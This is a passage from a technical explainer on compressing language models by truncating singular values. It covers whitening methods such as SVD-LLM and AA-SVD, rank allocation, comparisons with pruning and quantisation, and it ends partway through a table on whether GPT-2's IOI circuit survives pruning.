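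Direct comparisons with the SVD are scarce. Braun and colleagues rule out the SVD for the toy model by argument, because it can't return enough components, and VPD is compared mainly with transcoders. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) runs a fairer test. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit connects to only a few inputs and outputs, and fits them to preserve the layer's outputs on sample data. It then ranks and deletes these units and the exact singular components by the same procedure, and counts how many units and connections each method needs to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. This specifically tests the value of sparse connections. Running VPD's adversarial search on the singular components of the same 67-million-parameter model would test more directly what VPD's training adds.

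## How does truncating singular values compress a trained model?

To compress a model with the SVD, engineers keep the largest singular components of each weight matrix, drop the rest, and store the result as two thin matrices. The compressed layer needs no special hardware because it still uses ordinary matrix multiplications. However, the method saves less than one might expect, and the singular values of a language model's weights poorly predict which components can be removed without much harm to its performance.

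### Counting the parameters

A matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and rank $r$ is a product $PQ$, where $P$ is $m$ by $r$ and $Q$ is $r$ by $n$. The two factors hold $r(m+n)$ numbers, compared with $mn$ for the full matrix. The layer computes $P(Qx)$, so the number of multiplications falls in the same proportion. Storing the factors saves space only if

$$r < \frac{mn}{m+n}.$$

*FermiGrad-SVD* (Rausch, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the break-even rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it is 2,048, so dropping half of the components saves nothing. Saving 20% of the parameters requires dropping 60% of the components, which leaves a rank of about 1,638, and saving 40% requires dropping 70%. The overhead is smaller for elongated matrices. A 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix in GPT-2 small breaks even at rank 614, and saving 20% requires dropping 36% of its components.

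These are large cuts for matrices that aren't close to low rank. Removing the smallest 60% of a random square matrix's singular components would remove about 19% of its squared Frobenius norm. LASER removed an even larger share of components, but from only one matrix, whereas compression truncates matrices in every layer.

Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, truncated the singular values of the weight matrices in LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's first Llama models, keeping 80% of the matrices' parameters. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.68 to about 20,000. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. From the first layers onwards, the outputs were almost perpendicular to the original ones.

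The number of components removed doesn't explain this by itself. When Sinha and Fleuret kept the same number of components but chose them to preserve each layer's outputs on sample text, perplexity was only 7.89.

### Minimising the error in the outputs

Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that a layer receives on some sample text, known as calibration data, and let $C = XX^\top$ be their second-moment matrix. The squared error in the layer's outputs is

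$$\lVert WX - W'X \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big[(W-W')\,C\,(W-W')^\top\big] = \lVert (W - W')\,S \rVert_F^2, \qquad C = SS^\top .$$

If $S$ is invertible, $W'S$ has the same rank as $W'$. The task is then to find the matrix of rank $k$ closest to $WS$, and by the Eckart–Young theorem this is the truncated SVD of $WS$. The whole procedure is:

1. Run the model on the calibration data and add up $xx^\top$ over all the layer's inputs to get $C$.
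2. Add a small multiple of the identity matrix for numerical stability, and factor the result as $SS^\top$, usually with a Cholesky decomposition.
3. Take the SVD of $WS$ and keep the $k$ largest components.
4. Multiply by $S^{-1}$ to get $W'$.

The squared error equals the sum of the squared singular values dropped from $WS$, apart from the effect of the stabilising term. No other matrix of rank $k$ gives a smaller error on the same data.

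Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WS = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Plain truncation drops the smaller singular value of $W$, which is 2, and gives a squared error of $2^2 \times 9 = 36$. Dropping the larger one would give only $3^2 \times 1 = 9$. Truncating the SVD of $WS$ does drop the larger one, because the second coordinate has the larger singular value in $WS$. Multiplying the result by $S^{-1}$ recovers the 2 in $W$.

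In this example, the method only reorders the components of $W$. If the inputs are correlated, it also finds new ones. With the same $W$ and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

dropping the smaller singular value of $W$ costs 20 and dropping the larger costs 45, but the best rank-one matrix costs only about 5.4. It reads both coordinates at once, which works because they tend to rise and fall together.

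Rausch and colleagues use an equivalent formula that avoids inverting $S$. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ left singular vectors of $WS$, then

$$W' = U_k U_k^\top W .$$

These vectors are also the top eigenvectors of $WCW^\top$, the second-moment matrix of the layer's outputs. Activation-aware truncation therefore finds the main directions of the outputs and projects the weights onto them. The components it keeps generally differ from the singular components of $W$ that interpretability researchers study.

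### From Fisher weighting to whitening

*Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) attributed the damage from plain SVD to the fact that minimising error in the weights doesn't necessarily preserve performance on a task. Its method, Fisher-weighted SVD (FWSVD), uses squared gradients of the loss to estimate how much each weight matters. Standard SVD can't weight each entry separately, so FWSVD assigns the same importance to every entry in a row. It also needs a task and its training data, so it suits models already specialised for a task.

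*ASVD* (2023) scaled the weights by the typical size of each input coordinate before taking the SVD. This amounts to using a diagonal $S$, which ignores correlations between coordinates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the full matrix in *SVD-LLM*. They call this whitening because the inputs $S^{-1}x$ are uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction. Sinha and Fleuret point to an earlier method, DRONE (2021), that also minimised output error.

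*Low-Rank Prehab* (Qin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all of these methods on LLaMA-7B with 80% of the parameters kept. WikiText-2 perplexity was 20,061 with plain SVD, 1,727 with Fisher weighting, 11.14 with ASVD and 7.94 with SVD-LLM. With 60% kept, ASVD also failed, with a perplexity of 1,407, while SVD-LLM reached about 13. SVD-LLM has become the usual baseline, and newer methods mostly address problems that whitening does not solve.

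### Errors that build up across layers

Whitening assumes that each layer receives its original inputs $X$, but compressing the earlier layers changes these slightly, to $X'$. Sinha and Fleuret found that SVD-LLM's error in LLaMA-7B grows with depth. One remedy is to choose the compressed weights $W'$ so that $W'X'$ matches $WX'$, the original layer's output on the altered inputs. Another is to match $W'X'$ to $WX$, the original layer's output on the original inputs, which can also correct error from the earlier layers.

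This last problem has an exact solution too. Let $M = W X X'^\top (X'X'^\top)^{-1}$, the best matrix of any rank for predicting the original outputs from the altered inputs. Then

$$\lVert WX - W'X' \rVert_F^2 = \lVert WX - MX' \rVert_F^2 + \lVert (M - W')\,X' \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term doesn't depend on $W'$, and the second is the whitening problem again with $M$ in place of $W$.

AA-SVD also has a refinement stage. After truncating all the matrices in a transformer block (one attention layer and its MLP), it adjusts their factors together by gradient descent to match the original block's output. The next table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for LLaMA-7B with each objective.

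| What truncation preserves | 80% kept | 80%, refined | 60% kept | 60%, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, $W$ | about 20,000 | 7.35 | about 500,000 | 10.93 |
| Outputs on original inputs | 7.89 | 6.89 | 13.11 | 8.35 |
| Outputs on altered inputs | 8.22 | 7.28 | 14.87 | 8.54 |
| Original outputs from altered inputs | 7.68 | 7.08 | 12.19 | 8.52 |

The new objective is the best of the four before refinement. After refinement, the ordinary whitening objective gives the lowest perplexity, and Sinha and Fleuret use it in their final method. So AA-SVD's results come mainly from a short round of training in each block, which even makes a model work again after plain truncation has broken it.

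The advantage is larger on newer models. With 60% of the parameters kept, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rises from 6.24 to 76.31 under SVD-LLM and to 13.66 under AA-SVD. Several other methods address the same problem, including SAES-SVD, whose objective accounts for accumulated error, according to *LACE-SVD* (2026). In Sinha and Fleuret's comparison on LLaMA-7B, SAES-SVD ranked between SVD-LLM and AA-SVD at every ratio.

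### Dividing rank between matrices

The simplest rule gives every matrix the same fraction of its break-even rank, although some matrices matter much more than others. ASVD truncates one matrix at a time to several ranks and measures the effect on perplexity, so it misses interactions between layers. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate compression ratio for each matrix based on its theoretical truncation loss.

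Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, estimate how each component affects the model's loss. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, removing component $i$ of $WS$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\sigma_i\, u_i^\top G\, S^{-\top} v_i .$$

The estimate can be negative, meaning that removing the component should help. At each step, the method considers the smallest remaining component of every matrix and keeps a running total of the predicted changes. It removes the candidate with the smallest predicted increase if the total is zero or negative, and the one with the smallest predicted decrease if the total is positive. It stops when it has removed enough parameters, and the final ranks can differ between matrices.

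A simpler rule would remove the components whose removal is predicted to improve the model most. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-7B with 60% of the parameters kept, and perplexity rose to about 369,000. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes only, and this rule selects components with large predicted effects. Removing the smallest singular values of $WS$ across all matrices gave a perplexity of 32,750, probably because layers differ in the scale of their outputs and those with small outputs lose too much. Removing the components with the smallest predicted effect, whatever its sign, gave 12.0, and the zero-sum rule gave 11.4. So most of the benefit comes from keeping the components with large predicted effects, and balancing the signs adds a little.

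Compared with uniform allocation, the method cut query and key matrices more heavily and kept more of the MLP matrices. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* had found the same pattern with a different optimiser.

Abbasi and colleagues also offer an optional correction. Let $\Delta W$ be what truncation removed and $g$ the loss gradient at the truncated weights. They add

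$$\frac{\langle g, \Delta W\rangle}{\langle g, g\rangle}\, g ,$$

the smallest change with the same predicted effect on the loss as putting $\Delta W$ back, and then truncate again. (The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries.) The gradient is itself close to low rank, so the second truncation undoes little of the correction. Repeating this five times made little difference at 80% but cut perplexity from 45.17 to 20.41 at 40%.

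Rausch and colleagues instead learn the ranks by gradient descent. A rank is a whole number, so they replace the sharp cut with a smooth gate that multiplies component $j$ of a matrix by

$$F_j = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big((j - \mu)/(NT)\big)},$$

where $N$ is the matrix's full rank and $T = 0.01$. The gate is close to one for components well before $\mu$ and close to zero for those well after it. Training changes only the cut-off $\mu$ of each matrix. It minimises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, plus a penalty that grows until the model meets its parameter budget, and then rounds each $\mu$ to a whole number.

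For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the learned ranks nearly always beat both uniform ranks and those found by ASVD's search. Performance also depended heavily on the calibration data. The original model solved 75.9% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. With 90% of the parameters kept, the compressed model solved 46.3% after calibration on Tulu, a set of instructions and answers, but only 18.3% after calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

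Rank allocation can determine which abilities survive compression. Rausch and colleagues changed the objective to reward only correct answers to multiple-choice science questions. With 60% of the parameters kept, the model scored 60.3% on MMLU, compared with 34.1% under the general objective. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, fell to 25.6%, about chance for four-option questions.

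*Dobi-SVD*, another method that learns its ranks, truncates activations instead of weights. Abbasi and colleagues found that it took 19 hours on LLaMA-7B, compared with 8 minutes for SVD-LLM. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports that its rank allocation gains 4.0 percentage points over uniform ranks on a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Correcting the values that remain

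Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, ask whether the surviving singular values should change to make up for the missing ones. Near a minimum, a change $\delta$ in a matrix's singular values raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ contains second derivatives. Let $\sigma_C$ be the values to drop, and split $H$ into blocks for kept values ($S$) and dropped values ($C$). (These letters are index labels here, not the matrices used for whitening.) The best change to the kept values is

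$$\delta_S = H_{SS}^{-1} H_{SC}\, \sigma_C .$$

For example, suppose there are two singular values, and $H$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. Dropping a singular value of 2 raises the loss by 2. If the other singular value also increases by 1, the loss rises by only 1.5.

The correction would achieve nothing if the loss were the layer's squared output error. After whitening, the components contribute to that error independently, so $H_{SC}$ would be zero. The correction can help only because some output errors increase the model's loss more than others of the same size.

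Safari and Hutter estimate $H$ from gradients and apply the correction on top of SVD-LLM. With 30% of the parameters kept, the correction lowered perplexity from 945 to 46 on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. On LLaMA-2-7B, it lowered perplexity only from 253 to 233, and they had to shrink the correction to a tenth of its calculated size. Estimating $H$ for LLaMA-2-7B takes about 69 hours on one GPU, at 7.6 seconds for each of 32,768 samples, but the work can run in parallel and the same estimate can be used for every compression ratio.

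### Learned scaling

In *SigmaScale*, Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026) learn the scaling applied to the weights before truncation instead of calculating it. They multiply the rows and columns of $W$ by positive numbers, truncate the SVD of the result, and undo the scaling. They adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the output error.

In theory, SigmaScale can't beat whitening on output error at a given rank on the calibration data, because whitening already gives the smallest error possible and SigmaScale minimises the same quantity with a more limited transformation. Any advantage must come from elsewhere, such as its search for the rank of each matrix or better behaviour on text outside the calibration set.

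SigmaScale's results are mixed. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compressed with SigmaScale to 75% of its parameters scored 61.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 53.8% for SVD-LLM and 56.1% for ASVD+, a version of ASVD. SigmaScale's perplexity was slightly worse than SVD-LLM's at that size, and more than three times as high with half of the parameters. ASVD+ had lower perplexity than SigmaScale at every ratio on both models that Lavrinovics and colleagues tested.

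In their analysis, as training reduced the output error, the entropy in Roy and Vetterli's formula for effective rank also fell, by between 0.3% and 8.5% depending on the type of matrix. The error and the entropy were strongly correlated, so the scaling seems to work partly by concentrating the spectrum in fewer singular values before truncation.

### Preparing the weights before truncation

Many different settings of the weights give a model roughly the same loss, and some are closer to low rank than others. Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before truncating it. They add a penalty on

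$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the whitened weights. This is another measure of effective rank: it equals $k$ for $k$ equal values, and about 2.9 for the values 4, 2, 1 and 1. They then apply SVD-LLM as usual.

The image classifier ViT-B benefited the most from preparation. With 40% of the parameters kept in its compressed blocks, its ImageNet accuracy was 48.1% with preparation and 28.4% without it. Fine-tuning both versions raised these accuracies to 59.0% and 50.1%, narrowing the gap.

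On LLaMA-7B, the preparation improved WikiText-2 perplexity at every ratio, but Qin and colleagues had used 256 samples of WikiText-2 for it. On C4, a broad collection of web text, the preparation raised perplexity at the 80% ratio from 15.84 to 36.64. Instruction fine-tuning then lowered it to 10.99, compared with 12.23 for SVD-LLM after the same fine-tuning. The preparation therefore seems useful before fine-tuning, but harmful on its own if the model has to handle other kinds of text.

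### Results compared

The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity, except in the last row. Each entry in the "new method" column follows the order of the ratios.

| Method | Model | Parameters kept | SVD-LLM baseline | New method | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-SVD | LLaMA-7B | 80 / 60 / 40% | 7.94 / 13.11 / 53.74 | 6.89 / 8.35 / 13.67 | 5.68 |
| Zero Sum SVD | LLaMA-7B | 80 / 60 / 40% | 7.94 / 13.11 / 53.74 | 6.74 / 11.44 / 45.17 | 5.68 |
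| Zero Sum SVD, five corrections | LLaMA-7B | 80 / 60 / 40% | 7.94 / 13.11 / 53.74 | 6.43 / 9.45 / 20.41 | 5.68 |
| Low-Rank Prehab | LLaMA-7B | 80 / 60 / 40% | 7.94 / 13.73 / 66.62 | 7.03 / 11.12 / 46.75 | 5.68 |
| AA-SVD | LLaMA-2-7B | 80 / 60% | 8.41 / 16.47 | 6.84 / 8.55 | 5.47 |
| SVD-Surgeon | LLaMA-2-7B | 80 / 60 / 40% | 8.38 / 16.15 / 89.97 | 8.20 / 15.59 / 82.50 | 5.47 |
| SVD-Surgeon | OPT-6.7B | 80 / 60 / 40% | 12.05 / 15.27 / 53.23 | 12.01 / 14.22 / 23.39 | 10.86 |
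| SigmaScale, after fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90 / 75 / 50% | 13.31 / 18.15 / 39.83 | 8.95 / 18.48 / 138.63 | 7.21 |
| FermiGrad-SVD, MMLU accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90 / 80 / 60% | 53.0 / 42.3 / 27.1 | 59.1 / 51.9 / 27.8 | 67.8 |

The AA-SVD and Zero Sum SVD figures for LLaMA-7B are directly comparable because both papers use the same measure of size, 256 calibration samples from WikiText-2 and identical baseline figures. Zero Sum SVD is slightly better at 80%, and AA-SVD is clearly better at 40%. Low-Rank Prehab is roughly comparable with them, since its baseline figures agree with theirs at 80% but are worse at lower ratios. For LLaMA-2-7B, the baseline figures in the AA-SVD and SVD-Surgeon papers are also close, so AA-SVD's lead over SVD-Surgeon on that model is probably real.

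Zero Sum SVD chooses ranks, while AA-SVD uses uniform ranks and repairs blocks. Sinha and Fleuret doubt that existing methods for allocating ranks would transfer to AA-SVD, because its repairs change how much truncating each layer ultimately degrades the model.

The last two rows of the table aren't directly comparable with the others. The SigmaScale figures, including the baseline, were measured after fine-tuning. FermiGrad-SVD counts parameters that it never compresses, such as the embeddings, so its 80% doesn't represent the same amount of compression as in the other papers. Rausch and colleagues also report perplexity, but per word instead of per token, which gives higher numbers for the same model. Their row shows results after calibration on Tulu.

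Published figures can differ even for a single method. *ASVD* gives a perplexity of about 8.9 for both of its 7-billion-parameter models at a ratio of 0.8, while the later papers list 11.14 for LLaMA-7B.

Some papers also store part of the model at lower precision and count the savings in the compression ratio. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) introduced a format that packs parts of the factors into 8-bit numbers. For a square matrix, this format lets 80% of the original storage hold 80% of the components instead of 40%. In Abbasi and colleagues' comparison, the format lowered Dobi-SVD's perplexity on LLaMA-7B from 8.54 to 6.08. The table leaves out all results that count lower precision in the ratio.

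Lowering precision can save far more space than truncation for a similar perplexity. Abbasi and colleagues shrank LLaMA-7B to 40% of its original size by keeping 80% of the parameters and storing them in 8 bits. Perplexity was 6.73, compared with 45.17 when they reached the same size by truncation alone. Keeping 80% of the parameters without the 8-bit storage gave 6.74, so halving the precision barely changed perplexity.

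Rausch and colleagues reduce the overhead without lowering the precision. As with an attention head, different pairs of factors can have the same product, so they choose a pair in which one factor contains an identity matrix, which needs no storage. This leaves $r(m+n) - r^2$ numbers to store. A square matrix compressed to 80% of its original size can then keep about 55% of its components instead of 40%. The model runs more slowly than with ordinary factors, but still faster than the original in their tests.

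### What perplexity and multiple-choice tests miss

Most of these papers calibrate and test on WikiText-2, which makes the compressed model look better than it would on other text. With 60% of the parameters kept, Zero Sum SVD without corrections doubles LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 but multiplies it by nearly five on C4.

Multiple-choice accuracy can be misleading too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was compressed to 80% of its parameters, with learned ranks and calibration on MMLU questions. Its accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, fell only from 73.6% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to write out an answer, fell from 75.9% to 0.3%. *GA-SVD* (2026) also reports that existing SVD methods degrade text generation.

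Fine-tuning can repair much of this damage. Rausch and colleagues halved the size of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by removing 24 of its 80 blocks, fine-tuning it, and then applying FermiGrad-SVD to its MLPs. GSM8K accuracy fell from 65.5% to 2.8% in the SVD step, and a final round of fine-tuning raised it to 80.6%, above the original model's 77.9%. MMLU accuracy recovered only to 73.5%, below the original 82.0%. Fine-tuning apparently restored the ability to reason in writing more easily than lost knowledge, although the fine-tuning data may also have taught the model new skills.

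*LowRankArena* (2026) tested five SVD methods under one protocol and found that the best method depends on the model and the compression ratio. It also found that removing parameters often increases speed only to a limited extent. Abbasi and colleagues report a much larger gain, with LLaMA-2-7B processing text 5.6 times as fast at 60% of its size. Cutting the multiplications to 60% would explain a speedup of only about 1.7 times. The two runs may not be comparable, because activations took up 8 GB of memory with the compressed model and only 1 GB with the full model, so the GPU was probably processing much less text at once with the full model.

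## How does low-rank compression compare with other pruning, and does it preserve mechanisms?

Truncating an SVD is pruning in rotated coordinates. If you describe a layer's inputs and outputs by their projections onto the $v_k$ and $u_k$ respectively, the weight matrix becomes the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, and truncation sets its smallest diagonal entries to zero. Other methods prune in the model's original coordinates, or in a rotation that several matrices share. The choice of coordinates largely determines whether the pruned model runs faster.

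### What each method removes

The simplest methods set individual weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Wanda also considers the inputs, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. In each row of a matrix, it removes the weights with the lowest score

$$|W_{ij}|\;\lVert X_j \rVert ,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input coordinate $j$ on sample text. The square of this score is exactly what removing that one weight adds to the layer's squared output error. The earlier formula for removing a singular component gives the same quantity in rotated coordinates. But the errors from several weights in one row interact if the inputs are correlated, whereas those from singular components don't. SparseGPT takes these correlations into account and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

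Ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros, because it multiplies by them like any other number. Storing the zeros' positions also takes space. If half of a matrix's 16-bit weights are zero and one extra bit per position marks them, the matrix still takes 56% of its original space. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip zeros in a 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

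Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers. Deleting an MLP neuron, for example, removes one row of the input matrix and one column of the output matrix. Any hardware can multiply the resulting smaller matrices faster.

SliceGPT removes dimensions of the residual stream instead. Because the stream has no privileged basis, it can be rotated to line up with the main directions of its activations without changing the model's outputs. SliceGPT then drops the coordinates that vary least, which shrinks every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. It needs extra matrices to convert between the different rotations used at each layer, whereas truncation needs two new sets of directions for every weight matrix. Dropping a fifth of the stream's coordinates shrinks these matrices by a fifth, but truncating a square matrix saves nothing until half of its components are gone. However,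 slicing removes the same directions from all the matrices at a layer, while truncation can keep the most useful directions for each matrix.

| Method | What it removes | Score | Speed on ordinary hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Single weights | Weight size times input size | Little gain without a supported pattern of zeros |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | Output error after adjusting the other weights | Little gain without a supported pattern of zeros |
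| LLM-Pruner | Connected groups of neurons or heads | Estimated effect on the loss | Faster, with smaller matrices |
| SliceGPT | Rotated dimensions of the residual stream | Variance of the activations | Faster, with smaller matrices |
| SVD-LLM | Singular components of the whitened weights | Singular value | Fewer operations, but two multiplications per matrix |

### Perplexity, accuracy and speed

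The next table compares low-rank methods with structured pruning on LLaMA-7B, using WikiText-2 perplexity at the same memory budget. The pruning figures come from *SAES-SVD* (2026), and Sinha and Fleuret reuse them in their comparison. BlockPruner removes whole attention or MLP layers.

| Memory | LLM-Pruner | SliceGPT | BlockPruner | LACE-SVD | SAES-SVD | AA-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 9.88 | 8.78 | 9.40 | – | 7.17 | 6.89 |
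| 9 GB | 12.21 | 12.73 | 12.76 | – | 8.22 | 7.14 |
| 8 GB | 18.94 | 16.39 | 19.78 | 11.27 | 8.96 | 7.84 |
| 7 GB | 21.68 | 27.41 | 43.05 | 18.81 | 10.15 | 8.35 |

The low-rank methods perform better than the pruned models at every memory budget, although the budgets may not match exactly. AA-SVD's perplexity at 7 GB is the same as its perplexity with 60% of the parameters kept, and a model of that size takes up about 8 GB at 16 bits per weight. *LACE-SVD* gives 8.15 GB for the same ratio. But AA-SVD would still perform far better if its 7 GB result were compared with the pruned models at 8 GB.

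The choice of test text matters more, because calibration on WikiText-2 favours AA-SVD here. *LowRankArena* also measured perplexity on C4, using Llama-3.1-8B with 60% of the parameters kept and no retraining. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 9.10, and LLM-Pruner raised it to 34.85. The low-rank methods did worse, with 51.82 for MoDeGPT, the best of them, 461 for Basis Sharing and 1,188 for SVD-LLM. *LowRankArena* didn't include AA-SVD, so the two comparisons don't directly contradict each other, but a lead on WikiText-2 may not carry over to other text.

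Low-rank compression and other pruning methods score similarly on multiple-choice questions. For LLaMA-2-7B with 60% of its parameters kept, Sinha and Fleuret list average accuracies of 53% for Bonsai (a structured pruning method), 52% for AA-SVD, 51% for SliceGPT, 48% for LLM-Pruner and 40% for SVD-LLM, compared with 65% for the full model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* describes its method, without fine-tuning, as competitive with a fine-tuned LLM-Pruner.

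A compressed model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests can seem acceptable even when the model predicts ordinary text badly. In *LowRankArena*, Llama-3.1-8B compressed with SVD-LLM to 80% of its parameters scored 51.6% on seven such tests, well above the 35.7% expected from guessing, but its perplexity on C4 was 80.9, nine times that of the original model.

Measured speedups are smaller than the parameter counts suggest. *LACE-SVD* reports that LLaMA-7B runs 1.51 times as fast with 40% of its parameters removed. *LowRankArena* finds that the gains come mostly when a model processes a long prompt or many prompts at once, because arithmetic is then the bottleneck. A model generating text one token at a time spends much of its time reading weights from memory and starting each operation, and a factored layer needs two operations instead of one.

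### Quantisation as a baseline

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for example as one of 256 values (8 bits) or 16 values (4 bits) instead of as a 16-bit number. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the memory, and truncating a square matrix saves that much only if three quarters of its components are dropped. Going to 4 bits reduces the memory to a quarter, which would require dropping seven eighths of the components.

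Any case for truncation therefore needs a comparison with quantisation at the same memory, but few such comparisons exist. *LowRankArena* leaves quantisation out of its main ranking to isolate the effect of low rank. The best evidence is the result from Abbasi and colleagues described earlier, where mild truncation with 8-bit storage gave far lower perplexity than truncation alone at the same size. *SPQ* (2026) also finds that adding SVD to 8-bit quantisation saves further memory with little change in perplexity or speed. In its tests, SVD worked best on the attention matrices and structured pruning worked best on the MLPs, which fits the earlier finding that rank-selection methods cut query and key matrices most heavily.

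*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) compares pruned models with much smaller quantised ones, which may make pruning look better than it is. A version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored an average of 64.1 with 30% of its weights pruned, well above its scores with two 4-bit quantisation methods. The pruned model was 1.4 times smaller than the original, while the 4-bit models were four times smaller.

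Abbasi and colleagues point out that quantised models also need suitable software or hardware to run faster. Engineers can combine truncation with quantisation, so they usually have to decide how much truncation is worth adding to a quantised model.

### Low-rank plus sparse methods

Some matrices are hard to truncate but easy to prune, and others are the reverse. The 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has only 1,000 non-zero entries, but its singular values are all equal, so truncation has no small ones to drop. A matrix of the same size filled with ones has rank one, but its million weights are all equal, so pruning has no small weights to remove. The sum of these two matrices is neither sparse nor low rank, but one can store it exactly as a sparse matrix plus a rank-one matrix.

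*Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM* (2026) describes the simplest way to look for such a split, which is to set the largest weights aside as the sparse part and take the truncated SVD of the rest. This fails on the example. The sum has twos on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the method sets the twos aside and leaves zeros on the diagonal. The best rank-one approximation of what remains has a squared error of 999, no better than plain truncation of the sum.

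Alternately refitting the two parts works much better. The rank-one approximation has 0.999 in every entry. Subtracting it from the original matrix leaves 1.001 on the diagonal and 0.001 elsewhere, so the sparse part should now hold 1.001 instead of 2. Refitting the rank-one part then cuts the squared error to about 0.001.

*HASSLE-free* (2025) alternates in this way but minimises the error in a layer's outputs. *3BASiL* (2026) adds a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. With inputs $X$ as columns, it minimises

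$$\tfrac12 \lVert WX - (A + L)X \rVert_F^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W - (A + L)\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $A$ has a set number or pattern of zeros and $L$ has rank at most $r$. OATS, an earlier method, scales the weights according to the size of their inputs before splitting them, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains. *HASSLE-free* shows that OATS, Wanda and magnitude pruning are all special cases of its framework under particular approximations.

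On Llama-3-8B, *HASSLE-free* combined a 2:4 sparse part with a low-rank part of rank 64. It reports 12% lower WikiText-2 perplexity than existing methods that split weights the same way, and a 15% smaller gap to the full model on eight tasks. These figures don't compare the combination with truncation alone. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 part adds about 3% as many parameters as the original, so the method is closer to pruning with a low-rank correction than to an equal mixture.

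### Adding neuron importance

Activation-aware truncation treats every error in a layer's outputs as equally harmful. Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing What Matters*, weight the errors by how much each output neuron affects the loss. Let $y_i$ be the output of neuron $i$ and $\ell$ the task loss. Their method, NIDA-SVD, sets

$$D_{ii} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial \ell / \partial y_i)^2\big]}$$

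and minimises $\lVert D\,(W - W')\,X \rVert_F^2$ over matrices of a given rank. As with whitening, there is an exact solution. Writing $XX^\top = SS^\top$, one truncates the SVD of $DWS$ and multiplies the result by $D^{-1}$ on the left and $S^{-1}$ on the right.

Ntovas and colleagues compared NIDA-SVD with SVD-LLM V2 on BERT, fine-tuned for eight language-understanding tasks, with 10 to 50% of its parameters removed. At equal compression within each layer, NIDA-SVD did better in 35 of 40 cases. The gains were largest at 50%, where its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence implies another was 71.4%, compared with 67.3% for SVD-LLM V2 and 84.7% for the full model. Dividing the rank among the matrices within each layer according to their sensitivity raised NIDA-SVD's accuracy to 72.6%.

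Results depend on how importance is measured. When Ntovas and colleagues calculated it from the gradients of the weights, as Fisher-weighted SVD does, the results were worse than ignoring importance in 26 of 40 cases. This is possibly because a weight's gradient adds up contributions from every token in a text before squaring, so positive and negative effects can cancel. The neuron measure avoids this by squaring the effect at each token before adding.

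The tests use only small text encoders, and the method calculates importance from each task's full training set, so the results may not carry over to general language models. The paper's speedup of about 4.5 times for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, refers to arithmetic operations, not running time. It is larger than a 50% cut in parameters would suggest because the word embeddings stay uncompressed, so the other matrices lose more than three quarters of their parameters.

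### Do circuits survive pruning?

A compressed model can give similar answers through a different mechanism. Testing this directly requires a circuit that researchers already understand, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They made twelve pruned versions of the model by removing 30, 50 or 70% of either the heads or the MLP neurons. They removed these either at random or in order of weight size, smallest first, and didn't retrain the models.

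The table shows some of the results. Perplexity is measured on short children's stories, and the lead is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

| Removed | Perplexity | IOI accuracy (%) | Lead of correct name | Greater-Than accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 94.8 | +2.94 | 94.0 |
| 30% of heads, smallest | 23.4 | 51.4 | +0.20 | 66.1 |
| 30% of heads, random | 140.1 | 36.4 | −0.71 | 49.9 |
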